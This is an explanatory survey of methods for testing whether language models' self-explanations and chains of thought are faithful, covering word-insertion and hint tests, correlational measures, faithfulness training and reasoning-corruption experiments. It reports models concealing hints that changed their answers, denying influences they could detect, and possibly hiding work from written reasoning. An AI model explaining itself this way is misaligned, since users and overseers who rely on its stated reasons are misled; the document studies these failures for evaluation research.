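# Testing whether language models explain themselves faithfully: surface consistency tests and internal causal measures

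## What a self-explanation is and what would make it faithful

A large language model is a program that continues text. People often ask it why it gave a particular answer, and the explanation it generates is called a *self-explanation*. Getting one takes only one more prompt, and the result is in ordinary language and usually reads well, but it may not describe what actually produced the answer. Researchers have built two broad kinds of test to check this, one that changes the text going into the model and one that changes the numbers inside it.

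A fair amount of published work already assumes that a model's explanation of itself is true. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 papers, posted between April 2024 and June 2025, about models that write out their reasoning before answering. They had GPT-4o sort the papers by how heavily each one relies on that reasoning as an explanation. In 217 of them, the method or the safety argument fails if the written reasoning misdescribes the computation inside the model. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers. These figures are rough because a language model did the sorting.

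### One answer, two processes

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they relate. It answers "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. In one pair from SNLI, a Stanford dataset of 570,000 such items, the premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" and the hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Suppose a model correctly answers "contradiction" and, when asked why, gives a good explanation, which is that selling sticks means taking money for them.

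The model could have reached its answer the way the explanation describes, by combining "selling" in the premise with "not taking money" in the hypothesis and finding a clash. It could also have reached the answer without using the premise. Crowd workers wrote each SNLI hypothesis to fit a given label, and adding a negation is an easy way to write a contradiction, so the word "not" is a clue to the label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of the SNLI test items correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. "Nobody" was a strong sign of contradiction, and so was "sleeping", because sleeping contradicts nearly anything a person in a photograph might be doing.

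These clues still appear in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), where "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are the top features for contradiction in a model that sees only the hypothesis. The clues are stronger in items written by language models. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses alone reached 88% accuracy on items written by GPT-4, against 72% on SNLI's own. Large models can also ignore the premise by relying on memory. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) reports that they are more likely to affirm a hypothesis that their training data probably attests, whatever the premise.

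The shortcut alone probably couldn't have produced the explanation as well. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) added human-written explanations to SNLI in *e-SNLI*. They trained a network on the hypotheses alone and checked its first 100 test items by hand. It got 66 labels right but only 6.83 explanations, counting partial credit. They took this as a sign that explanations are much harder than labels to produce from spurious clues, which seems correct for that small network. But the bamboo explanation may still be unfaithful, because a model that also sees the premise can take its label from "not" and then, when asked why, use the premise to compose a good reason. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, make the more general point that the inner workings behind an answer and behind its explanation can differ,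 and might not even share parameters.

### Before the answer or after it

Everything so far concerned an explanation that the model wrote after its answer, which is a *post-hoc explanation*. The alternative is a *chain of thought* (CoT), reasoning that the model writes before its answer. The order matters, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, writes it out. Let $x$ be the question, $y$ the answer, $z$ a post-hoc explanation and $r$ a chain of thought. Read "$\sim$" as "the model draws the text on the left from the probabilities on the right". For the post-hoc case,

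$$y \sim p(y \mid x), \qquad z \sim p(z \mid x, y),$$

and for the chain of thought,

$$r \sim p(r \mid x), \qquad y \sim p(y \mid x, r).$$

In the first line, $z$ comes too late to have caused $y$, so it can at most be an accurate report. In the second line, $r$ is in the model's context when it answers, so the written reasoning can help produce the answer, though it need not. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is finding the perimeter of a right triangle. The written reasoning incorrectly gives the hypotenuse as 16. A later step adds "the hypotenuse length of 13", which is right, with no correction in between, so the 13 did not come from the sentence about 16.

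### Faithful and plausible

The standard vocabulary comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other. If the model answered "contradiction" because of the word "not", the sentence about selling and money is plausible but unfaithful, while "the hypothesis contains a negation" would be faithful but unconvincing.

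Explanations can help people make better decisions without being true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that "explains" each answer by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the silly ones, so their decisions improve, even though every highlight is false as a claim about what the model relied on.

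With language models, the practical danger is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, because nearly everything they write looks sensible. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. It attributes this partly to training that rewards coherent and helpful text, and partly to models' tendency to agree with the user. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the worst case is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasons.

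### Why nobody can look up the right verdict

Nobody can directly compare a model's explanation with the model's true process, though that would be the obvious way to test the explanation. Understanding why requires a rough picture of what is inside a model.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer uses attention to add information from earlier positions to each token's vector, then transforms each vector separately. The vector at one position and one layer is an *activation*. The model uses the last layer's activation at the final position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token based on these *next-token probabilities*, adds it to the text, and repeats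 the process. The numbers that determine these computations are the model's *weights*, or parameters. They stay the same from one question to the next, while the activations are computed anew for each text.

When the model explains its "contradiction" answer, it runs the same weights again, token by token, over a longer text. Through attention, later positions can draw on activations that the model computed while it was answering, so the explanation can use some trace of that process, though nothing forces it to. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the case, at least for transformers, when they argue that a model has no access to the process that generated its output and that genuine introspection is unlikely as a result.

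Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank similarly point out that nobody knows how the 7 billion parameters of even a small model interact to produce one prediction.

Human-written "gold" explanations don't help measure faithfulness either. The e-SNLI annotators saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label, and wrote down why the label is correct. Their explanations describe the example, not how a model chose its label. Scoring a model against them therefore measures plausibility, or how closely its explanation resembles a person's justification of the right answer. It would also penalize some faithful explanations, since an annotator would mark "the hypothesis contains a negation" as wrong even if the negation was why the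 model chose its label.

Sun describes two partial ways around this. In some work, experts label individual chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. Other work uses tasks where the intermediate steps that must have taken place can be inferred from the output. Both provide something to check explanations against, but only for the tasks studied, and it is unclear how far the results apply to ordinary use.

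Jacovi and Goldberg warn that every explanation method will fail if one counterexample is enough to make it unfaithful. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it leaves things out and will be wrong on some input. They would rather measure faithfulness by degree, for a particular model, task and set of similar inputs.

### Changing one thing

Researchers can intervene by changing one thing, holding the rest fixed, and comparing the outputs. The two processes behind the bamboo answer agree on the original item, but they give different answers if the premise is changed so that the woman gives her sticks away for free. A model that combines premise and hypothesis should now drop "contradiction", since she is taking no money, while a model that goes by the word "not" should keep it. Researchers can record whether the answer flips or, more finely, how far its probability moves.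 A fall in the probability of "contradiction" from 0.9 to 0.1 would mean the premise mattered a great deal, while a fall to 0.88 would mean it hardly mattered.

This relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the prediction assumption, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that this holds for large language models. Removing a comma can change an answer, and the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. Models have also continued to assign a sentiment to a text after experimenters deleted every word that expressed sentiment. Interventions still have some value, but a single changed answer is weak evidence unless we know how often the answer changes without a meaningful change to the input.

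Methods for testing self-explanations fall into two families. A *surface test* changes the text the model receives, either the question or the chain of thought, and measures only the output text or the answer probabilities. Examples include rewriting the premise and planting an error in the chain of thought to see whether the answer changes. An *internal causal measure* keeps the text the same, changes the activations or the weights, and records the effect on the output. For example, researchers can copy an activation from one run into another, or use training to remove the knowledge behind one step of the model's reasoning. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) switches off selected internal features and measures the drop in the answer's probability, both when the model answers directly and when it reasons first.

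Other authors classify these tests slightly differently. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish "contextual" tests, which alter the input or the reasoning, from "parametric" tests, which alter the weights. Sun's thesis adds a "mechanistic" group, which compares the chain of thought with activations or other internal signals. Some mechanistic methods only read the activations without changing anything, so they are internal measures but not causal ones in the sense used here.

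Input attributions are also hard to classify. An attribution is a number for how much one input token contributed to an output. Parcalabescu and Frank's measure, CC-SHAP, computes attributions by hiding input tokens in many combinations and measuring how the output probabilities change. It does this once for the answer and once for the explanation, then checks whether the two sets of attributions agree. Parcalabescu and Frank consider this a step closer to the model's inner workings, while Sun and colleagues classify it as a contextual test. That classification is correct in terms of where the measure intervenes, because it changes only the input. But unlike an ordinary surface test, CC-SHAP compares how the model used its input for the answer with how it used it for the explanation.

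### Two readings of "reflects the process"

The definition of faithfulness is ambiguous. Reflecting the process could mean correctly naming the factors the answer depends on, or correctly describing how the model computes the answer from those factors.

Barez and colleagues recount an experiment that illustrates the difference. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, add 36 and 59. Inside the model, some features did something like looking up a rough result for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60", while others did addition proper. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one. This explanation does rather well on the first reading, because the answer does depend on the two numbers it mentions, but it fails on the second. A simple change to the text, such as replacing 36 with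 37, won't expose the failure, because the answer should go up by one under either method. Barez and colleagues therefore list hidden shortcuts of this kind as detectable only with access to the model's internals.

The first reading suits anyone who wants to predict what a model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) follows it, judging an explanation by whether a second model predicts the first model's behaviour better after reading it. Parcalabescu and Frank hold the second reading, so they say that surface tests measure only whether a model's outputs agree with one another. However, the two readings don't correspond exactly to the two families of test. *NeuroFaith* (2025) uses an internal method, extracting the concepts that an explanation cites and checking inside the model whether they affect the answer, yet much of what it checks falls under the first reading.

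Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate to one another. They break this into four requirements. The steps must be *causally relevant*; a step fails this test if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. The conclusion must *causally depend* on the reasoning, which it doesn't if the model copied its answer from a hint in the prompt and wrote the steps to fit it. The account must be *complete*, leaving out no critical factor. Finally, the reasoning must be *sound*. This requirement fits poorly with the others, because a model that reasons badly and reports its bad reasoning accurately would seem to be explaining itself faithfully. Barez and colleagues partly concede this by calling soundness "not a strict requirement", but a little later they count all four as jointly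 necessary.

The second reading also needs some limit on detail, since a paragraph of English can't list every multiplication. Barez and colleagues settle for a simplified causal model that keeps only the parts of the computation that matter. This is sensible, but it leaves open who decides which parts those are. Parcalabescu and Frank run into a similar difficulty. They write that even when we can inspect the model's internals, it is unclear how far the parameters behind the answer and the explanation may differ before the explanation stops counting as faithful.

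## Does the explanation mention what changed the answer?

If a researcher inserts a word into a model's input and the answer changes, a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention that word. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) built a test on this idea in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*.

### Inserting a word

In one of their examples, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with his symphony, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answers "neutral" and explains that not all men are tall. When the researchers change "suit" to "blue suit", the answer becomes "contradiction", presumably because the suit in the premise is black. The new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", doesn't mention "blue", so the test counts it as unfaithful.

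Atanasova and colleagues ran the test on versions of T5-base, a small language model from 2020, which they trained to give answers and explanations on three datasets. The datasets were e-SNLI, CoS-E (commonsense questions), and ComVE, where the model picks which of two sentences violates common sense. They searched for insertions in two ways. The first put random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs, trying four words at each of four positions. The second used another T5 model, trained to propose words that fit a chosen label. The model failed an item if the search found any insertion that changed the answer but did not appear in the new explanation.

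With both searches combined, Atanasova and colleagues found such an insertion for up to 37% of the items in e-SNLI, 52% in ComVE and 59% in CoS-E. These percentages depend on how many words and positions the searches try, since each attempt gives the model another chance to fail. They acknowledge this and warn against reading the figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness. The test also judges only the explanation of the altered input. In the bamboo example, the word "not" was in the original input, so inserting some other word wouldn't show whether the model had relied on "not".

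The T5 results are old, but researchers still use the test. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses it to measure faithfulness, with 20 insertions per item. Models much larger than T5 also fail it. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, give an example from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which has 72 billion parameters. The premise is that an older man is sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and the hypothesis is that an older man is outdoors. The model gives "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When the building is described as "greyish", the model gives "entailment" a probability of 93.8% and explains that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. The explanation doesn't mention the building's colour, even though adding it changed the answer.

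The inserted word might change the answer indirectly, by making the model give more weight to another part of the input. An explanation that cited that part would then be at least partly right, even if it left out the inserted word. Atanasova and colleagues assume this is rare when words are only added, and leave checking that to future work.

### Rebuilding the input from the explanation

Their other test builds an input from only the reasons given in the explanation. If those reasons are enough to produce the answer, the model should give the same answer to this input.

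For e-SNLI, the researchers can build a new input from the explanation because most explanations follow templates, such as "X is the same as Y". They take X as the new premise and Y as the new hypothesis, provided that both are sentences with a subject and a verb. In one item, the model answers "neutral" and explains, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The new premise is "People are talking" and the hypothesis is "They are having a chat." On this pair the model answers "entailment", so the original explanation fails the test. For ComVE, the researchers replace the sensible sentence with the explanation. One model rejected "Monkeys have long necks" with the explanation "Monkeys have short necks", but when it saw those two sentences side by side, it rejected the one about short necks.

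Between 23% and 40% of the ComVE explanations failed, depending on the model. In e-SNLI, 8% to 10% of all items failed, but the researchers could rebuild only 39% to 45% of the inputs, so the failure rate among testable items was about 17% to 24%. They could not rebuild inputs for CoS-E because its explanations follow no fixed pattern.

Passing this test is weak evidence of faithfulness. If the bamboo explanation yields the premise "A woman is selling sticks" and the hypothesis "She is not taking money," a model that relies on the word "not" will answer "contradiction" again and pass. Failing is also hard to interpret, because the rebuilt inputs are much barer than the ones the model trained on. The two tests also rank models differently. Of the four ComVE models, the one with the fewest failures under insertion had the most under reconstruction.

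### Planting a hint

A random adverb usually doesn't change the answer, so finding one that does can take a long time. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) instead planted cues that favour a particular answer and checked whether the model's chain of thought mentioned them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the method to reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering.

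Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the cues used in this line of work. Researchers can give worked examples whose answers are all the same letter, mark one option with a visual symbol, hide the answer in XML metadata, or write that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. In their own version, Zaman and Srivastava first record the model's answer without a hint, then add a hint pointing to a different option. They consider only items where the model switches to the hinted option, and they count the chain of thought as faithful if it acknowledges the hint and unfaithful otherwise.

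*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in earlier evaluations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged as few as 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 as few as 39%. Young extends the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Some hints are fairly innocent, such as a user's opinion, while others offer the model improperly obtained information or a way to exploit the grader. Young concludes that faithfulness varies with the model's architecture, its training and the kind of hint, so a single acknowledgment rate doesn't describe a model very well.

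Newer versions also vary how the model receives the cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Rajani (2026) tests 15 models with cues about the user's preferences, drawn from sources such as emails and browser history. The cue appears either in the user's message or in a software tool's output, and the model either reads an explicit statement of the preference or has to infer it from the raw material. Where the cue appears matters for models that act on a user's behalf, because much of what influences them won't come from the user's message.

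### Passing without being faithful

The insertion and hint tests count an explanation as unfaithful only if the answer changes and the explanation omits the cause, so every explanation passes when the answer stays the same. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) points out that a score calculated over all examples therefore approaches its maximum when changes are rare. In the experiments by Siegel and colleagues, only 1.4% of insertions in ComVE changed the answer of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, so the model would score 98.6% by this measure even if it never mentioned an inserted word.

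When Siegel and colleagues restate the original test, they divide by the number of changed answers instead. This fixes the saturation but still ignores whether the explanation mentions words that had no effect.

Checking for a mention isn't straightforward either. Matching words or word stems misses paraphrases. If the inserted word is "joyous" and the explanation calls the horses "happy", the test records an omission. Atanasova and colleagues read 800 explanations by hand and found no paraphrases, so this probably didn't distort their results, but T5 wrote short explanations in set patterns and current models don't. Matching can also count a word as mentioned when the explanation only dismisses it as irrelevant. Siegel and colleagues tried using language models to judge mentions and found that difficult too.

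The most damaging fault is that a model can pass by mentioning everything. If its explanations repeat the whole input word for word, they will always contain the inserted word, and the test will find 0% of them unfaithful. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, showed that something like this happens in practice. They gave Llama 2 models human-written explanations to imitate, including some for ECQA, a set of commonsense questions whose explanations are long and repeat much of the question. When the largest model answered before explaining, the insertion test found 24% of its ECQA explanations unfaithful, compared with 29% for e-SNLI, so the ECQA explanations looked more faithful. But they mentioned most of the inserted words, at about the same rate whether or not the words had affected the answer, so a mention was almost no evidence that a word had mattered.

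### Correlating influence with mention

What an explanation ought to do is mention the words that matter more often than the ones that don't. Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore measure the correlation between how much each insertion moved the model and whether the explanation mentioned it. They call this the Correlational Counterfactual Test, or CCT. It measures influence by the *total variation distance* between the model's answer probabilities before and after the insertion,

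$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{x} |P(x) - Q(x)|,$$

where $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the probabilities of answer $x$ before and after. This picks up effects that a simple check for changed answers ignores. With two options, raising the probability of one from 49% to 51% changes the answer, while raising it from 1% to 49% doesn't, though the second shift is 24 times as large. On the Llama 2 results above, the CCT reverses the order of the datasets, giving 0.41 for e-SNLI and 0.08 for ECQA.

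The CCT needs answer probabilities, which companies don't always provide. The 2025 paper replaces them with a yes-or-no record of whether the answer changed. It calls this version the *Phi-CCT*, after the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. The Phi-CCT seems to lose little information, since it accounts for 92% of the variance in the CCT across the study's models, datasets and prompts, compared with 9% for the original test.

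An invented example shows how it works. Suppose researchers make 100 insertions with these results:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Answer unchanged | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The original test looks only at the top row, and finds 5 of 20 explanations, or 25%, unfaithful. Phi uses all four cells:

$$\phi = \frac{15 \cdot 60 - 5 \cdot 20}{\sqrt{20 \cdot 80 \cdot 35 \cdot 65}} \approx 0.42.$$

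Suppose the model mentions every insertion. Its score on the original test is 0% unfaithful, which is perfect. Phi is undefined because it is a correlation, and mention doesn't vary. If the model leaves out one of the harmless insertions, phi becomes 0.05.

Siegel and colleagues prove that a model can get a perfect score on the original test even when its mentions have no statistical connection to influence. Under the CCT or the Phi-CCT, such a model's expected score is at most zero.

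Another problem with correlation is that it depends on how often the insertions change the answer. In the example, the explanations mention 75% of the influential words and 25% of the harmless ones. At these rates, phi would be 0.50 if half the insertions changed the answer, but only 0.11 if one in a hundred did. When influential words are rare, mentioning harmless ones lowers phi a lot, so terse explanations score higher. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored higher when the prompt asked it to be concise, although it presumably chose its answers in much the same way.

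To avoid this problem, Siegel and colleagues ask each model for explanations at several levels of detail. At each level they record the share of influential words mentioned and the share of harmless words mentioned. They plot one against the other and take the area under the curve, which they call F-AUROC. It runs from 0.5, for explanations that carry no information about influence, to 1. In the invented example it would be 0.75, regardless of how many insertions changed the answer.

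They tested 75 models and found that the larger ones in each family were more faithful on all of these measures. This is encouraging, but they interpret it cautiously. In commonsense tasks, the reason a person would find convincing is often a competent model's real reason for its answer, so a model can score well by producing plausible explanations. The cases that matter most for safety are those where people would object to the true reason, and these datasets contain few of them. The insertions are also single adjectives and adverbs, though other researchers have since changed whole concepts, such as a person's gender. And if the input already contains one sufficient reason, adding another may not change the answer, even if the model relies on both.

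### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Any explanation leaves things out, and Atanasova and colleagues acknowledged that one that omits the inserted word may still be faithful to other factors behind the answer. Zaman and Srivastava object to all the work on hints on similar grounds. They argue that a chain of thought compresses an enormous computation into a few sentences, so an omitted hint may show only that the explanation is incomplete.

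They first reproduced the usual result. Across three small models, three datasets and three kinds of hint, about 80% or more of the chains of thought failed to acknowledge a hint that had changed the answer. For two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B, the lowest rate was 65%.

Then they applied two other tests to the chains that had failed. One replaces the chain of thought with three dots, and the other trains the model to forget individual steps. Both tests count a changed answer as a sign of faithfulness. In the dots test, 58 of 95 failed chains from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct passed in one setting, but none of 83 from Gemma-3-4b-it passed on another dataset. In the forgetting test, at least half of the Llama model's chains that could be evaluated passed. But this test only applies when the model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning, and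 in one setting 28 of 318 chains from a related model met that condition.

I don't think these results answer the charge.

Both tests measure whether the reasoning affects the answer, which Siegel and colleagues (2024) call *causal* faithfulness. The hint test instead measures what they call *explanatory* faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning reveals why the model answered as it did. A chain of thought can affect the answer without mentioning what influenced the chain itself.

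Zaman and Srivastava next argue that if a model omits the hint only for lack of room, sampling more responses should produce one that mentions it. They sampled 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ chains leading to the hinted answer would acknowledge the hint. For the professor hint, the estimate was nearly 0.9 for Gemma at $k = 16$ but stayed below 0.5 for the two small Llama models. For the metadata and visual hints, extra samples made little difference for the small models.

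They take the steady rise, and the contrast between hints, as evidence of incompleteness. However, this number can only go up as $k$ grows, whatever the reason for the omissions. Gemma acknowledged the professor in 17% to 20% of cases on a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of acknowledgment, the figure after 16 attempts would be about 0.95. For the metadata hint on one dataset, Gemma's single-attempt rate was 10 in 2,282, which chance alone would raise to only about 0.07 after 16 attempts. So both the steep curve and the flat one are roughly what random disclosure would produce. Also, someone using the model normally reads only one explanation.

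Their best evidence concerns how the hint reaches the answer. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the question with the hint, let $c$ and $c_h$ be the chains of thought the model writes for each, and let $p$ be the probability it gives to the hinted answer. Then they compute

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)], \qquad \text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)].$$

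To measure the direct effect, the researchers add the hint but keep the reasoning the model wrote without it. To measure the indirect effect, they remove the hint but keep the reasoning the model wrote with it. Using only chains that never mention the professor, they found an indirect effect distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. The hint therefore influenced the answer partly through the reasoning, so the model wasn't just adding reasoning to an answer it had already settled on.

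This shows that such reasoning sometimes affects the answer, but it can still fail to disclose the hint. In one example, a model given a hint reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that must be kept clear, which helps it arrive at the hinted answer. A reader would see a strange mistake and not know that a hint was behind it.

The counts themselves are also somewhat uncertain. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to judge whether each chain acknowledged the hint. On 100 chains they also judged themselves, the model agreed with them 80% of the time, but the error rates they report imply that it caught only 5 of the 16 acknowledgments they found. Answering "no" every time would have given 84% agreement. GPT-4o, a judge used in earlier work, missed 12 of the 16. The main comparisons held up when they kept only chains without any of the hint's words, but published rates of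 unfaithfulness clearly depend on the judge and on what counts as acknowledgment. With the professor hint on one dataset, every chain from Qwen-3-32B contained words related to the hint, yet 55 of 84 counted as failures because the judge's criterion required the model to state that the hint had influenced it.

The disagreement is partly about how to define faithfulness. Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to include every critical factor, so they would call an incomplete account of this kind unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava describe the hint test as measuring whether a model reports its sensitivity to a known intervention, which seems fair. When a model fails the test, its explanation has left out something that changed the answer, but the rest of the explanation may still be true.

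### Training a model to pass

If a test can score explanations automatically, developers can also use it as a training signal. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, did this with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. A correlation belongs to a whole dataset, so it can't score a single explanation. Their reward is a simple stand-in:

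$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the explanation mentions the insertion exactly when it changed the answer,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The researchers trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on e-SNLI and a set of questions about social situations, with text inserted into the prompts. Some versions were trained with random words inserted, and others with phrases such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The model wrote 16 explanations for each prompt, and training favoured those that scored better than the others. Half the insertions had changed the model's answer and half hadn't, so a model that always or never mentioned the insertion would get the reward only half the time.

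The Phi-CCT rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen on random words, and to 0.66 and 0.61 on the biasing phrases. On balanced data, if both kinds of error are equally common, a score of 0.66 means the explanation correctly mentions or omits the phrase about 83% of the time. Scores also rose on datasets the models hadn't trained on, reaching as high as 0.69.

The figures for biasing phrases may be unreliable, because the paper gives exactly the same scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for a separate experiment. In that experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. These models could often detect an influence but still didn't disclose it when asked to explain themselves, and often wrote that the inserted word had not affected their decision.

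Gains carried over much less well from one kind of insertion to the other. Llama, trained only on random words, scored 0.18 on biasing phrases. Training on biasing phrases produced no comparable gain on random words, and Qwen showed no such transfer in either direction. Cheah and colleagues take Llama's 0.18 as a hint that it had partly learned a general rule of disclosing whatever influenced it. That is possible, but one modest score from one model is weak evidence. They tested the trained models only on these two kinds of insertion, so the results don't show whether the models would do better on tests that damage their reasoning or examine their internals.

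The training also made explanations shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. Shorter explanations are less likely to include a wrong mention, but they give the reader less information. The models didn't copy more from the prompt, which would have been the crudest way to earn the reward. Before training, the researchers recorded which insertions changed the answer, and they never updated that record. If training altered the models' answers, some of the rewards were for disclosing influences that no longer existed, and some of the measured gain may come from answers changing to match the old record.

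Siegel and colleagues had warned in 2025 that a model trained on such metrics could learn to write explanations that mention only adjectives and adverbs, because those are what the test inserts. Worse, if training also rewards explanations that people approve of, the model could learn to be faithful except when people would dislike its real reasons.

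## Damaging the written reasoning and removing a step from the weights

A chain of thought can mention everything that influenced an answer and still play no part in producing it. To test whether the answer depends on the reasoning, researchers have damaged the text and checked whether the answer changed. They have also left the text intact and tried to remove the information it contains from the model's weights.

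### Four ways to damage the text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced four ways of editing a model's written reasoning that later work still uses. They tested these edits on a chat model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote its reasoning, which averaged four sentences, and then gave its answer in response to a second prompt. One question was what percentage of all "Huhulians" own at least four TVs, if 30% own a TV and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly chose 7.2%.

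In *early answering*, researchers cut off the chain of thought after each sentence and ask the model for its answer at that point. If the model already gives its eventual answer after one sentence, the remaining sentences made no difference. Lanham and colleagues call such reasoning "post-hoc", meaning that the answer was settled before the model finished writing, even though the reasoning comes before the answer in the text.

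*Adding mistakes* also tests this. A second model rewrites one sentence of the chain to include an error, and the original model continues from there and answers. In the TV question, the second model changed 24% to 20%. The original model then calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. A changed answer suggests that the model is using its reasoning, and an unchanged one suggests that it isn't.

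*Paraphrasing* tests whether the model hides useful information in its choice of words. Another model rewords the beginning of the chain without seeing the question, and the original model continues from there. In this test, a drop in accuracy is a bad sign, because it would mean the original wording carried information that a reader can't see.

The *filler tokens* test replaces the whole chain of thought with a string of "..." tokens. If the model is then more accurate than it is with no chain, it must be benefiting from the extra computation that more tokens allow, and could be doing work that its written reasoning doesn't show.

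Paraphrasing hardly changed accuracy, and filler tokens never improved it. The results of the other two tests depended heavily on the task. Lanham and colleagues summarized them by plotting how often the model kept its original answer against how much of the original chain it had, then taking the area over the curve. An area of 0 means the damage never changed the answer.

| Task | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
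|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

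Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three science datasets. How often it changed the answer was not closely related to how much it improved accuracy. On LogiQA, for example, it often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy.

Lanham and colleagues also measured how often models of different sizes changed their answers when allowed to reason. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, reasoning made less difference as the models got larger and as the sums got easier. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

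### When the model could have answered anyway

That conclusion doesn't follow from the measurements alone. The large model got 96% of the ARC Easy questions right without writing any reasoning, so cutting the reasoning short should have little effect. The written reasoning may be a justification made up after the answer was already determined. But it may also accurately describe steps that the model carried out internally and didn't need to write down to reach the answer. Cutting it short would leave the answer the same in either case. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, and suspect that larger models rely less on their written reasoning because they can often reach the answer without it.

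Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, argues that before damaging the chain, researchers should compare the model's accuracy with the chain to its accuracy on the question alone. If the two are about the same, the model may be answering from the question, and unchanged answers after damage to the chain aren't evidence about its role.

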